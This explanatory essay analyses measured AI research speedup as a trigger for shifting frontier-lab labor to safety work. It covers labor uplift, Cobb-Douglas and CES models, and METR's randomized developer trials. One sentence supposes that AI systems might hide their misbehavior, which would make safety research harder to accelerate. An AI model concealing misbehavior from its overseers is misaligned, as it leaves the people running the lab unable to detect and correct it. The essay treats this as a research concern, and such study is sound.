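# Measured AI Research Speedup as a Trigger for Shifting Labor to Safety

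## What a speedup trigger is and why a lab might want one

A speedup trigger is a rule that moves research labor toward safety once the measured speedup from AI passes a set level. It applies to companies that now use their own AI systems to do much of the work of building new ones. When AI speeds up AI research, problems with the new systems arrive sooner, so more of the research effort should go into finding and fixing them. The hard part is measuring the speedup, and doing so early enough to act.

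Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a level of this kind in its safety policy. It is called the doubling threshold, and it is reached when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. That level is within reach, since Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an outside analysis in November 2026 put the company's development at about twice the speed of a year earlier.

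### Inside a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's mid-2026 account of its own work, divides the labor into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea.

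*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) traces better models to two sources. A lab can use more computing power, as with GPT-3, which was roughly a scaled-up GPT-2. It can also make software progress, which means getting more out of the same chips by finding better algorithms, training methods and data. Software progress was quick even before AI helped much with it. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at constant performance fell by a factor of 18.

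Capabilities research is meant to make models able to do more, while safety research is meant to make them do what people intend and to catch them when they don't. One open problem in safety research is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A lab could classify some work as either kind. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful.

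An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents have changed researchers' daily work. According to Anthropic, its staff were copying short snippets out of chatbots in 2023; by 2025 agents were editing whole files, and now they run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization by mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

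OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research organization Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. AI agents have advanced furthest in the build phase. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Agents are also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. At OpenAI, agents increasingly monitor runs and fix broken infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with stuck experiments.

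People still make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, they set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write. Anthropic tried to measure models' judgment by having them propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, but in a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

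*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI R&D automation", here called AI research automation, for any use of AI to carry out parts of AI research, from suggesting hypotheses to whole teams of artificial researchers. A speedup trigger is meant for the long period between these extremes, when people still run the lab but AI also affects how fast it works.

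### The rule and its three parts

A speedup trigger is a rule that if a measured quantity reaches a certain level, the lab responds in a certain way. AI companies already have safety policies of this form. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a policy that names the capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it should stop until those protections improve. The conditions in those early policies were typically about what a model could do, whereas a speedup trigger depends on how much the lab's own research has sped up.

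Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, worked out a full example in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). His measure is the pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. He regards a tripling as dangerous and sets the warning level at a doubling, which a lab reaches when it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Suppose a lab used to halve the computing power it needed to train a model of a given ability every year. Three years of progress at that rate would reduce the computing power needed eightfold, so the lab would reach the warning level if it achieved that reduction in 18 months.

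Davidson's response is to pause development unless the lab has a list of protections in place. They include security against theft of the model, monitoring of the AI systems inside the lab, outside oversight and a speed limit on development. Another is a commitment to spend more internal inference compute (computing power for running models rather than training them) on alignment than on capabilities, for example more than twice as much. Alignment is the work of making models pursue what people intend. Davidson was least sure of this last protection, partly because alignment work may be hard to tell apart from other work. A speedup trigger makes this kind of protection the main response. The lab raises its safety share, the fraction of its research labor, human and automated, that goes to safety work.

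Why settle for that when a pause would do more? Mainly because labs may not carry out a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts, and one executive's explanation was that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead. Moving researchers costs less than stopping, so the promise has a better chance of surviving. (The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank, has proposed something similar for governments to encourage.)

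The response also has to specify where the labor goes. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the compute allotted to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2%. Other models absorbed about 85% of that compute. OpenAI concludes that restricted compute flows to other uses inside the lab. A rule that only restricts some work will mostly move resources to other work the lab chooses.

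### Why measure speedup

The best reason to use speedup as a trigger is that it bears directly on the danger, which is a shortage of calendar time. Suppose a safety team needs a year to understand a new kind of misbehavior and train it out. If AI research moves at triple its old pace, models will gain what used to be three years' worth of capability in that time, while courts, regulators and company boards will work no faster. In a note for Forethought, Davidson estimates that a lab that used to halve its training requirements every year would, at triple speed, gain a factor of eight in one year from better training algorithms alone. He likens this to the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but with no extra computing power.

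But if AI speeds up safety research just as much, the team's year shrinks to four months and the lab loses nothing, at least on that problem. OpenAI points out that an automated researcher can also do safety research, and some evidence supports this. In April 2026 Anthropic had agents work on the problem of weak models supervising strong ones. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

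Much of safety research has no such score. Chan and colleagues suspect that this makes safety work harder to accelerate than capabilities work, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. That seems right as a default, but it is a guess that labs could check by measuring the speedup in each. Their paper recommends tracking automation separately for the two kinds of work. A lab that found its safety teams speeding up fastest would need the trigger less.

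Speedup also reflects real use, which test scores may not. Most benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare models, cover software engineering but not how well a model chooses ideas. Benchmarks also can't measure further improvement once models reach a full score. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in real code, models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years. Benchmarks also don't measure what happens to the work after a model has done its part. When Anthropic's agents began producing far more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. A good measure of the lab's speed would include the time spent waiting for review.

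As speedup rises, so does the amount of labor a lab could redirect to safety. If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and AI lets each of them work five times as fast, the lab could move 200 people and raise its safety share from 10% to 30%. Its capabilities side would still do the work of 3,500 unaided researchers, up from 900 before AI. (This estimate is generous, because computing power for experiments has not grown fivefold and people are not interchangeable.) The move looks easy compared with the lab's own past, but labs compare themselves with rivals, and a similar rival that moved nobody would have the equivalent of 4,500 capabilities researchers.

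### How the signal can fail

A speedup trigger may fire late. Eth and Davidson warn that by the time a lab notices software progress accelerating, it may be too late to begin putting the needed practices in place. Davidson's 18-month window screens out lucky streaks but also delays the trigger. If the pace jumps suddenly, a lab could go from double to triple speed with hardly any warning, so he adds a separate test of whether AI can do research tasks on its own. This kind of delay may already have happened once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, so any delay probably did little harm.

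A lab may also measure the speedup badly. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed. The difference between the speedup they perceive and the measured speedup is called the perception gap. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's complaints included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

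The third worry is selective reporting, because the lab measures its own speedup and has to move labor to safety if the result is high. Outside review only partly addresses this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators deep access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be the true reason. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, which is much better than the company's word alone, but the public still cannot check the reasoning.

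None of this sinks the idea, to my knowledge of no rule that waits for certainty.

### What a builder has to settle

A lab first has to decide which speedup to measure. Task speedup is how much faster a given task gets done with AI than without it. Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now get done with it. Progress acceleration is how much faster overall AI capability is improving now than before AI contributed much. These can differ widely at the same lab in the same month. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with much uncertainty, that a lab whose overall rate of progress has doubled may have a labor uplift of around ten. A lab that sets its trigger at a speedup of two therefore needs to specify which speedup it means.

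Next comes the choice of instruments. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, already recommended several of them, and there are four main kinds:

- In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI and which without, and the experimenter compares the results.
- In a survey, researchers estimate how much more they get done with AI than they would without it.
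- Output records are the traces that work leaves behind, such as merged code, experiments run and hours of agent use.
- Capability trends show how quickly successive models improve, and whether that rate has risen.

A trial may not keep up with tools that change every few months, and a survey may not be able to correct for the perception gap. It is unclear how much of a rise in code or agent hours reflects a rise in research, or, if models are improving faster, how much of that is due to AI and how much to extra computing power. Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to suffice and recommend using several with different weaknesses.

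After choosing what to measure and how, the designer has to set the level low enough to leave time for the response but high enough that noise does not set off the trigger. Someone then has to take the measurement honestly, and someone outside the lab has to be able to check it. Finally, the response has to specify which researchers, agents and computing power move, to what safety work, and for how long. Existing commitments can be vague about the response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at its automated R&D threshold to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, but a lab could do that without moving any researchers.

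## Deciding which speedup to measure

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff, in a survey, said Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4x as productive. Yet the company judged that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a doubling. These findings can both be true because staff productivity and overall progress are different quantities. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, gave this as the likely explanation for why his own estimate of labor uplift at Anthropic was well above the company's figure for overall progress.

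### Four quantities at one lab

Task speedup is how much faster a researcher does one kind of task with AI. If an AI agent lets her write code in a quarter of the time, her task speedup on coding is 4x. If coding used to fill half her week and AI helps with nothing else, the same week's work now takes an eighth of a week for coding plus half a week for the rest, so she finishes it 1.6 times as fast. She can do somewhat better by moving the freed hours to whatever work is now most valuable, and 2x is a reasonable guess for her overall speedup (it follows from the Cobb-Douglas formula explained below).

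That 2x is her labor uplift, which Ryan Greenblatt calls "serial labor acceleration". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains it as the multiple at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI but employees who do everything that many times faster, including meetings and thinking. Hiring that many times more people would be worth much less. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days while one passes outside.

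When a lab asks its staff how much AI speeds up their work, the wording of the question affects the answer. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported gain in speed was 3x, but the median gain in the value of the work was 1.4x to 2x. The gain in value is smaller because people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor, because researchers have to test their ideas. If effective labor doubles while experiment compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress speeds up by perhaps 1.4x. Overall capability also depends on training compute, the computing power used to train the model, and faster researchers don't give the lab more chips. Progress acceleration is therefore even lower, at about 1.2x. This lab could truthfully report 4x, 2x, 1.4x or 1.2x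 in the same month.

### From doubled progress back to labor uplift

The derivation of the 1.4x and 1.2x figures is easiest to follow in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year. In its example, a lab normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9x. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81x, which a lab at double pace achieves in one.

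Now suppose that chips arrive no faster than before. Compute still contributes 3x, so algorithms have to contribute the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27x. That is three triplings (27 = 3 × 3 × 3), compared with one in an ordinary year. Counting triplings is the same as working in logarithms, which makes sense here because capability scores have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute. Software progress therefore has to run at three times its old rate for overall progress to run at twice its old rate.

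In general, if *w* is the share of the old progress that came from software, and *S* is the current rate of software progress divided by the old one, then progress acceleration *P* is

$$P = (1 - w) + wS$$

In Anthropic's example *w* is one half, so *P* = (1 + *S*)/2.

The remaining step is from software progress to labor, for which most people in this debate use the Cobb-Douglas production function. It is an economist's formula for the output of two inputs that work together. Each input is raised to a power, its weight, and the results are multiplied:

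$$S = U^{a} \times C^{1-a}$$

*U* is labor uplift, *C* is experiment compute relative to its old growth path, and *a* is the weight on labor. Because the weights add to one, doubling both inputs doubles the output. With equal weights, doubling only one input multiplies output by the square root of two, about 1.41. If experiment compute stays on its old path, *C* is 1 and *S* is the square root of *U*, so tripling software progress requires a ninefold labor uplift.

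The same formulas explain Anthropic's two statements when used to calculate overall progress from labor uplift. A labor uplift of 2x gives 1.41x software progress and about 1.2x overall. An uplift of 4x gives 2x software progress and 1.5x overall. Even if the staff's 4x figure had been exactly right, overall progress would still have been well short of a doubling. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

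The even split between compute and algorithms is a convenient assumption, but the answer doesn't depend on it much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that include 3x a year for pretraining alone and 10x for the whole training process, while training compute grows 4x to 5x a year. With those figures, software accounts for between 42% and 60% of progress, and the uplift needed for a doubling falls from about 11x to about 7x across that range. A harder problem is that some algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in very large training runs. If so, software and compute don't simply multiply, and a lab that found better algorithms might not get their full benefit until it had more chips.

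### Cotra's tenfold uplift

Cotra made this calculation in November 2026, after METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. She estimated that software progress would have to be about 2.5x to 3x faster, then widened the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it were both uncertain. With equal weights, the labor uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x.

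She next accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, labs kept up a steady pace by hiring and buying more compute. A lab that moves faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, while its human workforce grows only about as quickly as before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. She roughly estimates that the required uplift reaches 10x after several months, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

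Ten could easily be too low. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues have research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required about twice the effort to keep the pace steady. A lab at triple software speed gets a factor of two ahead of its old schedule in about four months. On that calibration, it would then need twice the research effort to maintain its speed. With equal weights, that means four times the labor, which raises Cotra's 4x to 9x to 16x to 36x. If Anthropic's uplift is really nearer ten, either ideas have not become harder to find that quickly or something other than labor has contributed.

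Software progress can also speed up because a lab has more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab has good reason to buy more experiment compute when its researchers become faster, since labor and compute are each more useful when there is more of the other. In the equal-weights formula, a lab with twice the experiment compute it would have had on its old path needs only a 4.5x labor uplift, instead of 9x, to triple its software progress. Estimating labor uplift from software progress therefore requires accurate figures for the lab's compute.

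### What a true fourfold uplift would mean

In April, Greenblatt argued that Anthropic's survey figure of 4x would be a very big deal if it meant labor uplift in the strict sense, but he didn't believe the uplift was that large. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55x. He gives labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, and assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. On those assumptions, a 4x uplift would make software progress about 2.15x faster and overall progress about 1.75x faster, which is close to the doubling threshold. He said he would cut his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 if the uplift were really 4x, mostly because that would show the models were more capable than he had thought.

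By the same arithmetic, Greenblatt estimates that doubling progress requires an uplift of about 5.3x. Kwa uses Greenblatt's weights and gets 3.5x, but that figure is for doubling software progress alone, so it is too low for a threshold that also counts training compute. The result is quite sensitive to the weights. Greenblatt considers labor weights from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and over that range the required uplift falls from about 21x to 3.7x.

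Anthropic instead estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or 40x if the starting point is the survey figure. Greenblatt was very skeptical, and noted that about 8x is enough in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With the even split in Anthropic's own policy, 40x is right only if labor's weight is about 0.3, which means experiment compute matters more than twice as much as researchers do. That assumption isn't absurd, but a company that relies on it to decide how worried to be should publish it, or at least let outsiders review it, as Greenblatt asked.

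### If labor can't stand in for compute

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If *U* grows without limit, so does the pace of software progress. Many AI researchers think this is wrong, because past some point a lab with no spare chips has to wait for its experiments to finish, however good its staff are.

The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, allows for this. With equal weights it is

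$$S = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}U^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine, when σ is above 1, and complements when it is below 1. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When the inputs are complements, software progress can't exceed a fixed multiple of its old rate, however fast the researchers get, unless compute grows faster too.

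For the lab in Anthropic's example, with experiment compute on its old path, the results are as follows.

| σ | Overall progress at 4x uplift | Overall progress at 10x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress | Ceiling on software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.5x | 2.1x | 9x | none |
| 0.83 | 1.45x | 1.9x | 12x | 32x |
| 0.71 | 1.4x | 1.7x | 22x | about 6x |
| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.4x | no uplift is enough | 2x |

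The value of σ makes little difference at a 4x uplift, but it matters a lot for whether the pace of progress doubles. If σ is below about 0.61, labor uplift alone cannot double the pace, so a trigger set at a doubling would fire only once extra compute had made up the difference.

So what is σ in AI research? Nobody has a good estimate. Epoch AI pointed to US manufacturing, where economists have put the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide, and that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Economists' estimates come from adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and from periods when the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two. He also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. An unlimited supply of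 superb researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the failing ones early and optimize every part of the code, and he doubts that all this would speed up software progress by less than 10x. (This last argument is close to circular, since a guess about the ceiling is a guess about σ in another form.)

Davidson's best point is that researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those because the largest models grow too. But algorithmic progress has not slowed down, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade and the number of near-frontier experiments has therefore been falling.

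The one attempt to estimate σ from data on AI labs gave two incompatible answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how far the labs shifted toward compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. With compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

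Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data include only 27 observations, one per company and year. The researchers also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%.

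Other papers have assumed an answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, no labor uplift would speed up algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within research as complements but leaves experiment compute for later work.

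AI researchers tend to side with the skeptics. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for compute. But more recently, in October 2026, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If progress there has doubled mainly because of faster labor, a σ below 0.6 is hard to defend. A low σ remains possible, however, if extra experiment compute caused much of the increase, as Tadepalli argues.

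A lab could learn more than this fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be rough, but managers choose between researchers and compute every week, so any lab that adopts a speedup trigger should at least ask them.

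### Choosing the quantity for a trigger

Task speedup is the easiest of the four to measure and the least suitable as a trigger. A lab can time people on a sample of tasks and have an answer in weeks. But a 10x speedup on coding may barely change the pace of research if people spend most of their day on something else. The lab would then move staff to safety for no good reason, and would probably trust the next trigger less.

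Progress acceleration is in principle the best speedup to measure, because the danger comes from capabilities arriving faster than safety work can deal with them. A lab can also estimate it from models' scores, without asking anyone to imagine working without AI. But it rises late and changes little as labor uplift grows. Labor uplift has to go from 2x to 4x to move overall progress from 1.2x to 1.5x, a difference that noise could easily hide. METR's estimate of progress acceleration at Anthropic ranged from roughly 1.3x to 3x, which corresponds to a labor uplift of 2.6x to 25x in the equal-weights formula. Kwa worries that a threshold on such an insensitive measure won't be reached until AI has automated more than 90% of coding.

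Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if it is plausible that AI automation is substantially responsible. This condition makes sense for detecting a feedback loop, but a safety team loses just as much time when the extra speed comes from new chips. A lab that cares mainly about how much time its safety team has might drop the condition.

Software progress leaves out the growth of training compute, so it is closer to what the research staff produce. It still lags, because the lab has to train models before it can see how much its new algorithms help. Outsiders can hardly check it, since estimates of the compute behind models released after 2024 are uncertain. A lab can also speed it up by buying more compute for experiments, so faster progress doesn't by itself mean that AI is doing more of the research.

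Labor uplift seems the best choice for the main measure, with progress acceleration as a check on it. Labor uplift rises before capabilities do, and it measures how much extra labor the lab has and could therefore spare for safety work. But nobody can observe it, so someone has to judge what the lab would get done without AI. Fewer people will be able to judge that well as memories of working without AI fade.

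A lab that mainly fears runaway progress could also measure how much research productivity rises with each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks). Cunningham and colleagues calculate that productivity must rise by about 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. If Anthropic's staff went from no uplift in February 2025 to 4x with Mythos Preview, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising. This measure would be useful as a second warning, but it is a poor basis for a staffing rule because it combines an uncertain uplift with several other uncertain numbers.

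Whichever quantity a lab picks, it should write down how it will convert that quantity to the others before it takes any measurements. At a 10x labor uplift, overall progress would be between 1.4x and 2.1x its old pace, depending on which of the table's assumptions the lab uses. A lab that chose among them after seeing its results could nearly always find one that kept its estimate of overall progress below a 2x threshold.

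## Measuring with randomized trials

A randomized trial can replace some of the guesswork about labor uplift with measured times. A coin flip decides whether participants may use AI on each task, and the difference in average time between the two groups of tasks gives an estimate of task speedup.

Random assignment matters because people don't choose at random when to use AI. If they use it mostly on easy tasks, it will seem to save time even when it saves none, and if they use it only when stuck, it will seem to waste time. With enough tasks, random assignment makes the tasks done with AI about as hard as those done without it, including in ways nobody thought to record. Each participant also works under both conditions, so one very fast programmer can't change the result much.

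Participants should also define their tasks before randomization. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that several earlier studies instead counted lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise with no gain in productivity when AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

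### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and Rush ran their own trial at METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

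METR paid the developers $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that they wanted to work on anyway. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Before each coin flip to determine whether AI was allowed, the developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. All developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

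Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is a task speedup of 0.84x, or in plain words a slowdown. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

*T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. A task with AI allowed takes *e*^β times as long as a task with the same forecast but no AI. METR estimated this ratio at 1.19.

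Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They thought they had worked at 1.25x their unaided speed when they had worked at 0.84x, a perception gap of about 1.5x.

They could still tell which tasks suited AI better than others. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. But they were wrong about the overall speedup, which a speedup trigger depends on.

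### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten reasons why the code looked as it did. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, they were too optimistic about AI, which may explain why they kept using it when they were free to stop. They may also have kept using it because it made work easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

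METR found evidence against six other possible explanations for the slowdown. Screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the developers' own time reports (25% against 24% on the same tasks). Developers broke the no-AI rule in only 3 of the 54 recordings that METR checked. The models were also close to the best available at the time. The evidence on the remaining ten explanations was mixed or missing. For example, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, which might mean they did more than the task required, but a difference that large could be chance. All of these comparisons split a small data set further, so none is strong evidence alone.

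Many programmers didn't believe the result. A developer who blogs as lmorchard wrote that it contradicted a month of his own experience, and objected to the small sample and the specific scenario. He has a point about the size of the slowdown, since the interval runs from almost nothing to 39%. But the developers' forecast of a 24% saving lies far outside that interval. So the trial is much better evidence that people overestimate AI's help than that AI slowed them by any particular amount.

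Inexperience with the tools is harder to rule out. Almost all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR saw no improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with it. An apparent speedup of about 25% beyond 50 hours came from a single developer. Another developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his tasks in the over-50-hour group brought its speedup to roughly zero.

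METR accepts the objection about mature codebases, and says AI may well help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Researchers at a frontier lab probably do both kinds of work. They know the main training code well, but they also write a lot of code that they use for one experiment and then throw away. A lab would need to run its own trial to find the average effect across both.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

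METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February but called them an unreliable signal. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

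The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part if they had to do half their work unaided, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, because being assigned to do them without AI would be so painful. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

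Withholding tasks in this way hides speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each. With AI, all ten take 62 hours instead of 100, a task speedup of 1.6x. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial covers only the other six and shows a speedup of 1.1x. Suppose better tools then cut three more tasks to two hours each, and the developer withholds those as well. The true speedup rises to 2.4x, but the trial still shows 1.1x.

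The actual bias in METR's trial was probably smaller, since only a minority of tasks and developers seem to have been missing. But the bias will grow as tools improve, and a trigger based on this kind of trial would fire late.

Other problems were less serious. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. Agents also led some developers to take on different tasks, and for those tasks the time saved is a poor measure of the value gained. METR later distinguished between the two in its survey of technical workers.

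On balance, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned against posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% gain, and correctly noted that METR never claimed one. Still, the shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The ten developers who came back may have differed from the six who didn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration" but doesn't give a number.

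### Trials that found gains

Several earlier trials had found that AI helps programmers. In 2023 Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56% faster. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, who completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. According to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), the less experienced developers gained more.

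| Trial | AI tools | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | one small web server | 56% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | assistant weaker than GPT-4 | professional developers' usual work | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | own mature projects | 19% more time |
| METR, returning developers | tools of late 2025 | own projects | 18% less time |
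| METR, new developers | tools of late 2025 | own projects, some newer or smaller | 4% less time |

The early trials found gains with weaker models than those in METR's 2025 trial, which found none, so better tools can't explain the difference. The type of work explains more of it. Models saw many programs like a basic web server in training, and the programmers who wrote one had no existing code to fit it into. Cui and colleagues studied real work, but they counted pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), so some of the 26% increase they found may reflect smaller changes. Differences in tools matter more when comparing METR's two trials, since the same ten developers appear in both.

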